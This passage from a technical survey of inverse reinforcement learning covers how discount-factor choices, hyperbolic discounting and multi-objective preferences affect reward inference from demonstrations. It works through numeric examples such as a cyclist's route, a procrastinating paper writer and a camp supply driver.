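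These tests also shortened the horizon by cutting it off after fewer steps than the demonstrator's 20, not by lowering γ. Xu and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) proves that no discount factor reproduces a cut-off. For example, a planner that counts only the next two rewards ignores the third however large it is, while a planner with γ = 0.5 counts it at a quarter of its value. The paper's method learns how far ahead a person plans in each state, choosing among depths of 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for highway driving.

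*Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) studies a lower discount factor in a different setting, where the learner has a few expert trajectories and additional suboptimal ones. Sampling errors in this setting can distort the learner's estimates of how often each action occurs in each state.

### Choosing γ by cross-validation

Since the theory does not say which γ to use, the analyst has to choose it from the data. Xu and colleagues did this as follows:

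1. Split the recorded state-action pairs at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation.
2. Draw 20 discount factors uniformly between 0 and γ₀.
3. For each one, learn a reward from the training pairs and find the policy that is optimal for that reward with the same discount factor.
4. Count the validation states in which this policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's.
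5. Keep the discount factor with the fewest errors, along with its reward.

The selected policies made far fewer errors than policies learned with γ₀ and did almost as well as an oracle that learned from all the pairs and chose γ by checking every state. Jiang and colleagues found similar success in ordinary planning: threefold cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size.

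With real recordings, the candidate values of γ should extend almost to 1 if γ₀ is unknown. The analyst should put each whole trajectory into either training or validation, as in any held-out test, and keep using the reward with the γ that produced it.

The procedure is least reliable with few demonstrations, which is when the choice of γ matters most. Fifty recorded pairs leave 10 for validation, so the 20 candidates can receive only 11 different scores and some must tie. A policy that is wrong in a fifth of all states will make zero to four errors on those 10 pairs in 97 per cent of samples. Jiang and colleagues suggest taking the smallest γ when several are equally good, because it needs the least computation. But when the tie is due to a tiny validation set, that choice may be wrong, because the best γ was high when data were scarcest. Rotating the validation set so that every trajectory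 serves in it once uses the data better, but with 20 candidates and five rotations, the analyst has to run IRL 100 times.

Cross-validation is also meant to find the γ that predicts best, which may not be the demonstrator's. For instance, a γ of 0.6 predicted the cyclist's commute as well as the true γ did.

### Demonstrators who plan over different horizons

When several demonstrators share a reward but discount the future differently, their differences can help identify both the reward and the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care teams that take patients off ventilators at different speeds. Teams that do this more aggressively give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

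Cao and colleagues had already shown that two known discount factors can be enough to identify a shared reward. Yao and colleagues ask what happens when the discount factors are unknown. They assume entropy-regularised demonstrators, whose action probabilities satisfy an equation for every state and action:

λ log πₖ(a in s) = expected r(next state) + γₖ × (expected Vₖ of the next state) − Vₖ(s)

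Here πₖ is demonstrator k's policy, λ sets how random it is, and r is the shared reward. Vₖ(s) is the value of state s to demonstrator k. If the analyst knows the policies and guesses the discount factors, the only unknowns are the reward of each state and each demonstrator's values. The equations are then linear, and there are three possibilities:

- They contradict each other, so no reward explains all the demonstrators with those discount factors.
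- They have one solution, apart from a constant added to every reward. This happens when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns.
- They have many solutions.

Wrong discount factors can also produce a single solution, so a single solution is not necessarily the true reward. More demonstrators make such a false solution less likely, since each adds one equation per state-action pair but only one unknown per state. With four states and three actions, two demonstrators give 24 equations for 12 unknowns, though many of the equations are redundant. A third adds 12 equations and only 4 unknowns.

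Yao and colleagues tested this in that small world by trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With two demonstrators, every pair of different discount factors had a reward that explained both policies perfectly. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly: when the transition probabilities and discount factor changed, policies trained on them lost more than half of the achievable return on average. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors had a reward that fitted, both in this world and in two larger grid worlds. These are three designed examples, so they do not prove that three demonstrators are always enough.

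Yao and colleagues prove that fitting the reward and the discount factors together by maximising the discounted log-probability of the recorded actions may fail to reproduce the demonstrators' policies. The discount factor also weights this score, so lowering it can improve the score without improving any prediction. For example, a model that gives every recorded action a probability of one half has a total score of −6.9 with γ = 0.9 and −1.4 with γ = 0.5. The cross-validation procedure above avoids this because its error count gives every validation pair the same weight.

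Their own method searches over sets of discount factors and solves an IRL problem for each set. In the small world, its maximum entropy version estimated the discount factors as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. It correctly ranked the demonstrators by patience there and in both grid worlds, but did not recover the exact values. One reason is that the algorithm accepts any solution that matches the demonstrators' feature totals within a tolerance, so it accepts more solutions than the exact equations would allow.

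This is harder with few demonstrations because the identifiability result assumes that each demonstrator's action probabilities are known exactly, including those of rare actions. When the analyst estimates them from a few recordings, the equations will usually be slightly inconsistent even with the true discount factors. The analyst then has to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, and a looser tolerance means accepting wrong discount factors, along with the rewards that fit them.

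## Inferring aims whose benefits come late

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a dull task every day for 99 days to gain something important on day 100. An analyst who assumes this person enjoys dull tasks will predict 99 per cent of their actions correctly. An analyst who understands the goal can predict all of them, but even small mistakes about how the task leads to the goal can reduce that accuracy to below 99 per cent. The explanation that predicts best may therefore be wrong about what the person wants.

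### Why the wrong explanation predicts well

The problem remains when the models are scored by the probabilities they give instead of by their number of correct predictions. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the dull task a probability of 99 per cent every day. Its total log-probability over the 100 days is −5.6, mostly because of day 100. A model with the right goal scores better only if it gives the person's actions a typical probability above 94.6 per cent. If it slightly overestimates how often people take a day off and gives 94 per cent, it scores −6.2, which is worse than the enjoyment model.

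A held-out test is unlikely to help. Five days picked at random from the 100 have a 95 per cent chance of missing day 100, the only day on which the two explanations clearly differ.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that this problem arises only in a toy example. Real behaviour has finer detail, and someone studying for an exam will study differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun. The objection is partly right. Suppose the person picks one of three chapters each evening, and the enjoyment model gives each chapter an equal chance. If the goal model gives the chapter the person picks a 36 per cent chance instead of 33, it gains 7.6 in log-probability over 99 evenings, more than the enjoyment model lost in total. But if the goal model is slightly wrong about which chapters the exam covers, and gives the chapter the person picks only 31 per cent, it loses 7.2.

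They reply that people have expected this kind of advantage before and been wrong. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, but language models built on trees predicted the next word less accurately than n-gram models, which look only at the last few words. The tree structure mattered mainly in rare cases, so getting it right barely improved the average score. Today's large language models have no built-in trees either, but they learn long-range structure from enormous amounts of text. The reply is strongest when an analyst has only a handful of demonstrations, because that is far less data.

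The choice of explanation matters once circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal becomes available, the enjoyment model still predicts that the person will continue the dull task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. In this example, the predictions would be about what the person does on day 100 and when offered a shortcut.

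Even a reward function that predicts someone's behaviour well in new circumstances may not capture what they want. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. A reward for smoking predicts Bob's behaviour in a wide range of situations, but it doesn't follow that he values smoking. They say that giving more weight to choices people make after long reflection might help, but that turning this into a workable algorithm remains difficult.

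### Snapshots of many people

To infer an aim whose benefit comes late, an analyst needs recordings of whole plans, which are scarce. Internet services have vast numbers of short recordings of different people, but seldom a full record of one person over months. Economists call data that follow the same people over time *panel data*, and data on different people at each point in time *repeated cross-sections*.

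Cross-sectional data don't show how individuals change. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points between two polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6 per cent may have switched to the candidate and 4 per cent away.

Now suppose an analyst observes 1,000 people for one day each and finds 990 of them doing the dull task. All 1,000 could be at various stages of the same 100-day plan, or 990 could enjoy the task and 10 could dislike it. The analyst could tell these possibilities apart by following just one person for 100 days.

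An editor's note to the post points out that short recordings would not be a problem if the analyst knew the person's entire policy, since that includes what they do at every stage of the plan. But this works only if the recorded state includes how far the person has got in the plan, which often can't be seen in a snapshot.

Long recordings can also leave out the benefit. A web company may know that someone read course notes on most evenings, but not that this helped them pass the exam and get an internship. Because the data include only the reading, it looks like something the person enjoys.

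A few long demonstrations are the more useful kind of data, but an analyst can lose that advantage by cutting them into short pieces to fit a shorter horizon.

### Alice puts off her paper

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper she cares about. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which doesn't change it. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. If she misses the deadline, she gets no reward. Alice waits until the last day to work.

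An optimal agent would never do this. If the paper is worth the effort, the agent starts on day 1 to avoid the penalty for delay, and if it isn't, the agent never writes it. So if we assume the agent is optimal, each day of waiting is evidence that R is less than 1.

They inferred R with two behavioural models. The first assumes that Alice is optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The second allows that she may instead discount hyperbolically, by an unknown amount. After six days of waiting, inference with the first model gave high confidence that Alice did not care about the paper. When she finished it on day 9, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the first model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. Inference with the second model never gave confidence that Alice didn't care.

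An analyst who assumed optimality and stopped recording on day 6 would therefore be confidently wrong, but recording all nine days would have revealed almost nothing about R.

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). To see how it produces procrastination, suppose that k = 1 and that Alice's reward for the paper, R = 2.6, arrives the day after the work. This is well over twice the effort of writing it, which counts as −1. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37, because a day's delay halves the weight of the effort but reduces the value of the reward by only a third. She therefore decides to work tomorrow, and makes the same decision each day until day 9, when she can no longer put it off. She works then because 0.30 is better than nothing.

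### A slightly wrong discount factor

Even if people do discount exponentially, the analyst has to know their discount factor γ. Suppose the person with the 99-day task acts optimally, and each day of work has a reward of −1. They will start on day 1 only if the reward on day 100 is at least (γ⁻⁹⁹ − 1)/(1 − γ).

| Assumed γ | Smallest gain that justifies 99 days of work |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 170 |
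| 0.98 | 319 |
| 0.95 | 3,190 |
| 0.9 | 339,000 |

The same behaviour implies a gain almost twice as large at γ = 0.98 as at 0.99. We cannot tell which value of γ is right from a recording of one person finishing the task.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an analyst with the wrong γ cannot guarantee a reward with exactly the right optimal policies. They presumed that a γ close to the true one would lead to similar policies, but left the question open. A year later, they returned to it using STARC distance. They proved that if γ is wrong by any amount, then even with unlimited data the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is no closer to the true reward than a reward with no preferences.

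The theorem applies to any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including all three standard ones, as long as actions affect what happens next.

The proof relies on shaping canceling out only for the γ it was built for. Suppose a potential Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, shaping adds 990 for entering that state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. For a planner with γ = 0.99, these cancel because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. For a planner with γ = 0.98, they leave 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10, so each entry to the state earns a spurious reward of 10. A potential of 1,000,000 would leave 10,000. A smaller error in γ doesn't limit the spurious reward, because a larger potential can offset the smaller error.

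For a cyclist with γ = 0.98, the road to the office is worth 7 and the park 9.8. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.99 and the algorithm happens to return a reward shaped with a potential of −1,000 in the park. That reward fits the recordings as well as the unshaped one, and the shaping doesn't change which route the planner chooses with 0.99. But with the cyclist's own γ of 0.98, the shaping lowers the park's value by 10, to about −0.2, so the planner chooses the road.

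An algorithm that can't return such rewards is much safer. If the analyst fixes the arrival reward at 10 and learns only the traffic weight, assuming 0.99 instead of 0.98 changes the estimate from −3 to −2.9. Skalse and Abate suggest, as they do for their other worst-case results, that restricting the class of rewards may avoid the problem.

Their 2023 paper gives an example of such a class: rewards that are zero except on one transition. They say that γ then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, which is true when outcomes are certain but not always when they are random. For example, a 50% chance of an immediate reward of 1 is worth 0.5, while a certain reward of 1 five steps later is worth 0.59 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.33 at γ = 0.8, so the optimal choice depends on γ. The class also leaves out most cases of late benefits, because it can't include both a penalty for each day's work and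 a reward at the end.

Even when the reward is restricted, a wrong γ can distort the estimate if the benefit comes very late. In the table above, the analyst already knows that each day of work has a reward of −1 and that the only other reward comes on day 100. Using 0.99 when the true γ is 0.98 still nearly halves the estimate of the smallest gain, because the error compounds over 99 steps, compared with only one for the cyclist's ride.

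### People who change their minds

Hyperbolic discounting raises a further difficulty because it can make people's preferences change over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym, where buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. But after the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

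"Optimal" then no longer has a single meaning, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A *resolute* agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naïve* agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change it, so it buys the membership and goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent anticipates that it will change its mind, so it goes home without buying anything.

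An analyst who assumed exponential discounting and perfect optimality would have to explain the naïve agent's behaviour by some benefit from owning a membership.

Alice, who always plans to work tomorrow, is naïve. A sophisticated Alice with the same reward and the same k would write the paper on day 3. She would foresee that if she didn't work that day, she would not work until day 6. From day 3, working on day 6 is worth only 0.27, compared with 0.30 for working at once. The analyst therefore has to decide whether Alice is naïve or sophisticated, as well as how steeply she discounts.

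Knowing both would still not be enough to say what a more patient Alice should do. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of all three agents in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. They prove that in nearly all such environments, even unlimited recordings of a hyperbolic discounter leave the reward too ambiguous to identify the best policy under exponential discounting. The only possible exception is when γ equals 1/(1 + k), so that both kinds of discounting give the same weight to the next step, and even then the problem remains in some environments.

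A cyclist who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the road at 7 and the park at 10/2 = 5. The recordings fit equally well if entering the park is worth 5 and arriving at the office from there is worth nothing. Suppose someone recommends a route for the cyclist using γ = 0.9, because steep discounting seems short-sighted. The park is then worth 9 under the first reward, which is more than the road, but 5 under the second, which is less. The recordings therefore don't show which route the cyclist would choose with more patience.

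These results assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's discount function. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong one, such as exponential discounting for someone who discounts hyperbolically.

### Giving late steps more weight

Discounting can also distort the comparison between the learner and the expert. Many IRL algorithms match how often the two visit each state, but weight a visit at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, all the steps after step 500 together carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, argue that this creates a bias against policies with long mixing times, which take many steps to settle into their long-run pattern. A learner that copies only the expert's early behaviour may score better than one that starts differently but eventually behaves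 like the expert.

Their remedy changes which steps an adversarial algorithm compares. The algorithm picks a random step in a trajectory, jumps ahead by a random number of steps, and trains the discriminator on the state and action there. If both choices are uniform, the average sampled step is about three-quarters of the way through the trajectory.

They tested this on three simulated robots that walk, run or hop. As the jumps became longer, the difference between the learner's and the expert's visits fell by 25 to 60 per cent. On two robots, the average cost under the true objective also fell by a factor of two to four, but it stayed about the same on the third.

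Jarboui and Perchet also tried changing the original algorithm's discount factor from 0.99. Lowering it to 0.9 made the bias worse, and raising it to 0.999 made policy training less reliable. Neither change worked as well as the new sampling method.

These experiments support giving late steps extra weight when the aim is imitation, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. In all of them, the original algorithm already gave every recorded step equal weight in the comparison and applied the discount only when training the policy, so the improvement came from giving late steps more than equal weight, not from undoing a discount in the comparison. Jarboui and Perchet also did not vary the mixing time. None of the tasks has a benefit that comes only at the end, because the robots repeat the same short movement. The results concern the learned policies, so they don't show whether the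 rewards became more accurate.

### Why a shorter horizon can still help

Xu and colleagues found that a discount factor below the demonstrator's own can reduce overfitting, which seems to conflict with all this. But they judged their method by how well its policies performed, not by whether the learned reward matched what the demonstrator wanted.

A policy can improve while the reward becomes a worse description of the person's aims. Suppose an analyst has recorded the first 50 days of the 99-day task, and four goals would explain them equally well. Only the true goal requires the person to continue the task, while the other three require a switch on day 51. An algorithm with a long horizon that picks one of the four at random will find the true goal and predict the rest of the plan correctly a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it will get almost all of the rest wrong. With a short horizon,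 the goal is too distant to matter, so the algorithm infers that the person enjoys the work and predicts that they will continue. That prediction is right on 49 of the remaining 50 days, so the short horizon copies the person's behavior better, even though it always infers the wrong aim.

The copy may also be worse than its error count suggests. Suppose the gain comes from an exam that the person has to sit on day 100, and the policy studies that day as usual. Only one action in 100 is wrong. But if γ = 0.99 and passing is worth 200, the person's plan was worth 10.9 at the start, while 100 days of study without the exam are worth −63.4. An error count is therefore a poor way to choose the horizon when a single late action matters so much.

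Rewards learned with a short horizon also depend on that horizon. If the effective discount factor is 0.9 and the demonstrator's is 0.99, shaping with a potential of ±100 in one state adds a spurious reward or penalty of 9 per visit when someone plans with the demonstrator's discount factor.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify some property of the reward under the correct behavioural model, no incorrect model is guaranteed to identify it either. This result applies to unlimited data. With few demonstrations, a wrong γ can still reduce chance errors, as any simplifying assumption might, but it can't supply information about the reward that the demonstrations lack.

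An analyst who only wants to copy behaviour can therefore choose the horizon that predicts best, as long as the copy also gets the decisive late actions right. An analyst who wants to know the demonstrator's aim should fit the reward with every discount factor that seems plausible for that person and report the range of answers. For the 99-day task, if γ could be anything from 0.98 to 0.99, the recording shows only that the smallest gain that would justify the work is between 170 and 319 times the effort of a day's work. Asking the person what the work is for may narrow that range more than many further recordings would.

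## Deciding whether one reward can represent several objectives

The person with the 99-day task had a single aim, but most demonstrators have several. A driver may want to arrive quickly, save fuel and avoid hurting anyone. An IRL algorithm that returns one reward function has to combine these aims into one number per step, and some ways of balancing objectives can't be represented that way.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a multi-objective problem as a decision process with k reward functions that share the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Each policy then has k expected returns, one for each objective, and usually no policy has the highest return for all of them. The problem therefore also needs a rule that ranks policies by their returns. Scalarisation combines the k rewards into one, most often through a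 weighted sum.

### What one Markovian reward can rank

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current step. Skalse and Abate prove that if one Markovian reward ranks all policies as the rule does, then some weighted sum of the k rewards also gives that ranking. Therefore, no Markovian reward can represent a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum, over state-action pairs, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. The return is therefore linear in the visits, and so is each of the k totals. If the single reward's return depends on the visits only through the k totals, it must be a weighted sum of those totals. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group's preferences.

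A coin toss shows which rules fail. Under any single reward, tossing a coin between two policies has an expected return halfway between theirs, so it cannot be better than both. Suppose policy A has totals of (10, 0) and policy C has (0, 10). The coin toss then has (5, 5). Skalse and Abate give four rules that no Markovian reward can express, except in degenerate cases:

- *Strict priority* uses the second objective only to break ties in the first. A weighted sum must give the second objective some weight to break ties, but then a large gain in it outweighs a tiny loss in the first. The exception is when all the objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.
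- *Best worst case* ranks policies by their lowest total. A and C both score 0, but the coin toss scores 5. The exception is when the same objective has the lowest total under every policy, because the others then never matter.
- *Number of thresholds met.* With a threshold of 5 for each objective, A and C meet one each and the coin toss meets both. The exception is when every policy meets the same thresholds.
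- *One objective subject to a minimum on another.* Suppose the first total must be at least 5 and the second should then be as high as possible. The coin toss beats A, which achieves nothing on the second objective, and C, which misses the minimum. The exceptions are when all policies meet the minimum, when none do, or when both objectives rank policies in the same order.

Strict priority is the easiest of the four to approximate. If the policy must come from a short, known list, without randomizing between policies, a large enough weight on the first objective ranks them correctly. But the same weight can rank a new option too high if that option loses very little on the first objective and gains a lot on the second.

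### Why a good fit gives no warning

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, but demonstrations usually show only one. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under a Markovian reward for following it. A flexible IRL method can therefore always fit a demonstrator who follows such a policy, however they balance the objectives.

Even when the model allows for noisy choices, a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator's aims reduce to one reward. In the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1, a reward equal to the log-probability of each action reproduces any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

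Suppose a driver supplies a remote camp that needs both water and food every day and cannot store either overnight. The driver can bring 10 crates of water (A), 10 crates of food (C), or 4 crates of each (D), and always chooses D.

No weighted sum with positive weights makes D the best choice. If the weights are w for water and 1 − w for food, A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5, while D always scores 4. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe the general problem that some of the best available trade-offs lie in a concave part of the frontier, where no linear weighting makes them optimal.

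An algorithm that allows negative weights will find a fit, but the resulting reward favors delivering as little as possible. With a weight of −1 on both water and food, D scores −8 while A and C score −10. If a bigger truck could carry 6 crates of each, this reward would rank that load last. A negative weight on something the demonstrator clearly wants is therefore a reason to doubt the weighted sum.

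A more flexible algorithm may learn a reward of 1 for D and 0 for A and C. This reward predicts every future delivery as long as the options stay the same, and nothing about it looks wrong. But it gives no guidance about a load of 6 and 6, or 9 and 3, because it does not capture why the driver chose D.

### Good on average or good every time

The driver could also toss a coin each morning to choose between A and C. Whether this is better than D depends on whether the rule, which takes the smaller of the two amounts, applies to the average totals or to each day's totals. The table gives both results.

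| Choice | Average water and food | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each day's smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The third column is the utility of the averages, and the fourth is the average of the utilities. A driver who cared about averages would toss the coin, which leaves the camp missing either water or food every day. Choosing D makes sense only for a driver who needs both objectives served in every episode.

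Skalse and Abate's four rules all apply to averages. In a separate analysis, Skalse and Abate study the utility of individual episodes for a risk-averse agent with one reward. Such an agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Risk aversion is usually modelled by applying a concave function to the return, so that each additional unit is worth less. They prove that for γ of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can produce these transformed returns across all conceivable trajectories, because if a second reward ranks them all as the first does, its return is only a rescaled and shifted version of the first reward's return.

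A single reward can represent several objectives in some environments. The driver makes one choice a day, so a reward of 0 for A and C and 4 for D expresses the rule exactly. But suppose the driver makes two trips a day, each bringing one crate of either water or food, and the day is worth 1 if both water and food arrive and 0 otherwise. The value of the second crate then depends on what the first trip brought, so a reward based only on the current trip can't express the day's value.

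### Objectives with different discount factors

Even a plain sum of objectives can fail if they discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

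| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again and end up with the worst of the four plans. Alice put off her paper because she discounted hyperbolically, whereas here each objective is discounted exponentially and the reversal comes from adding them.

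No Markovian reward can make the best plan the only optimal one. Because there is just one state, every such reward has an optimal policy that chooses the same action every day.

Pitis proves a general impossibility result from four axioms:

1. The combined preference, like each objective, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. It can therefore rank uncertain prospects by their expected value.
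2. Preferences are dynamically consistent: what seems best today for tomorrow onwards still seems best tomorrow.
3. If two prospects are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall.
4. The method of combining works for any set of objectives, and each objective can affect the result.

The first and third axioms imply, by Harsanyi's theorem, that the combined value is a weighted sum with the same weights in every state. If two plans differ only in how much play they offer from tomorrow onwards, today's sum multiplies that difference by the weight on play and by play's discount factor. The second axiom requires today's combined value to equal today's reward plus tomorrow's combined value multiplied by a single discount factor. The two calculations agree only if that single factor equals play's. By the same argument, it must also equal work's, which is impossible if play and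 work have different discount factors. If all the objectives have the same discount factor, the axioms do not conflict.

One could avoid the result by rejecting an axiom, and Pitis notes that the conditions on rational choice and dynamic consistency are debated. Dynamic consistency also has the unattractive consequence that preferences on the first day determine what happens forever.

### The defence of scalar reward

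The *reward hypothesis*, associated with Richard Sutton, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton went as far in 2015 as to deny that problems with several objectives exist at all.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and aversion to risk. They also prefer the scalar problem because they regard it as the general one, whereas solutions to specialised problems don't usually generalise. Their main hypothesis, however, is that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. That could be true even if many human goals do not fit into one reward.

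Their definition of the problem also lets the environment depend on the whole history of interaction, which answers part of the objection. A reward given at the end of each day, equal to the smaller of that day's two totals, is a single number and expresses exactly what the camp's driver wants. But memory doesn't help when the rule is about averages. Under any scalar reward, with or without memory, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of A and C, so it can't be better than both.

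Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar cannot represent strict priority, and that the vector problem is more general because a single reward is a vector of length one. They add that an agent which has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, and can explain a bad decision by showing which objective it sacrificed. As evidence that animals do not combine pain and hunger in one signal, they note that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. This is suggestive, but Pitis's theorem makes the point about time scales more precisely.

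Some limits on Markovian rewards matter less in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample in which the reward would have to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markovian reward, but it also provides efficient algorithms that determine whether a given task has one and construct it if so. To use them, the analyst has to specify the task, for instance as a list of acceptable policies, and a few demonstrations of one policy don't provide enough information to do that.

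The debate is mostly about designing agents, where someone chooses the reward, but in IRL the demonstrator has already chosen how to balance the objectives. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar Markovian reward, so they are misspecified whenever the demonstrator's preferences have another form. If the demonstrator uses a weighted sum, the analyst only has to estimate the weights. Otherwise, there are three main ways to fix the model.

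### Rewards that remember

The first repair is to add to the state any history that the reward depends on. For the driver who makes two trips, that is the item brought on the first trip. Leaving it out can harm imitation as well as reward inference. Suppose the driver brings both water and food every day, with water first on half the days and food first on the others. If the recorded state includes only the trip number, water and food each appear half the time on each trip. A policy fitted to those frequencies brings both on only half the days.

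If the state records the full history, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten trips, and a few demonstrations would cover very few of them. A running count of water crates has only 11 possible values and is enough here, but the analyst has to know to count them. The analyst can check whether adding a count like this improves predictions on held-out trajectories. If it does, the demonstrator's choices depend on history or on something else missing from the state.

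For objectives with different discount factors, Pitis's method needs only one additional number per objective. The weight on each objective starts at its chosen value and is multiplied by that objective's discount factor at every step. In the work and play example, both weights start at 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

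The repair makes IRL harder because the weights depend on when the plan began. After ten days, the weight on work is about 360 times the weight on play, although the two weights started equal. An analyst who starts recording at that point would conclude that this person hardly values play.

Pitis also offers a compromise in which the influence of past weights gradually fades, so that the first day does not decide everything. The resulting preferences are not strictly consistent over time, and the analyst would have to infer or assume how fast the influence fades.

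### Keeping the objectives separate

The second repair is to learn a vector of rewards and a rule for comparing the totals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has a vector of Markovian rewards that characterises it. Skalse and Abate outline a method for optimising a policy under any rule that is a smooth function of the totals. The method computes how each total changes with the policy's parameters, then adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves the rule's score. Existing algorithms handle rules that set strict priorities or minimum requirements.

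With IRL, the analyst then has to infer the rule as well as the rewards. The driver's choice of D fits a rule that ranks loads by the smaller amount, but it also fits one that ranks them by the product of the two amounts, which is 16 for D and 0 for the others. If a load of 9 and 3 becomes available, a driver following the first rule would still choose D (4 against 3), while one following the second would choose the new load (27 against 16). More recordings of choices among the same three options would never show which rule is right.

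A vector reward therefore removes a false assumption but increases the ambiguity. It helps most when the analyst already knows the separate objectives, perhaps because someone measures them, and can ask the demonstrator about new combinations of them.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

The third repair treats some objectives as limits. A constrained decision process has a reward to maximise and one or more costs, each of which must stay below a threshold. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers these limits from demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

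1. Find the best policy for the known reward under the current constraints, starting with none.
2. Compare it with the demonstrations. If it takes a shortcut that the demonstrator never takes, infer that the shortcut is forbidden.
3. Find the best policy again, and repeat until it reproduces the demonstrations.

Most of these methods assume that the reward is known, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. A cyclist who rides through the park on all ten recorded mornings may strongly dislike traffic, or may have promised never to ride in it. If the park closes, leaving only the road, a cyclist who dislikes traffic might still ride to work, but one who made the promise would stay at home.

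Liu and colleagues call a constraint soft if some trajectories may exceed the limit as long as the average does not, and hard if every trajectory must keep the cost to its minimum. A soft requirement for at least 4 crates each of water and food would allow the coin toss between A and C. The requirement would have to apply every day to leave D as the only choice.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why replacing a constraint with a penalty, so that a single reward covers both objectives, can fail even with the best penalty. Suppose the camp needs an average of at least 5 crates of water, and the driver should otherwise bring as much food as possible. The best policy is the coin toss. Now give each crate of food a value of 1 and each crate of water a value of λ. If λ is below 1, the planner always brings food, and if it is above 1, the planner always brings water.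 At exactly 1, A, C and every mixture of them are equally good, so the planner may still choose C and bring no water.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem carries over to IRL. In some constrained problems, every optimal policy randomises, but any reward IRL can return also has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy breaks the constraint.

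They also prove that demonstrators who obey the same constraint may need different penalties to explain their behavior. Suppose two drivers are allowed to speed on at most half their trips, and speeding is worth 2 to one and 10 to the other. Both will speed on exactly half their trips. A penalty makes this optimal only if it cancels the gain from speeding, so it must be 2 for the first driver and 10 for the second.

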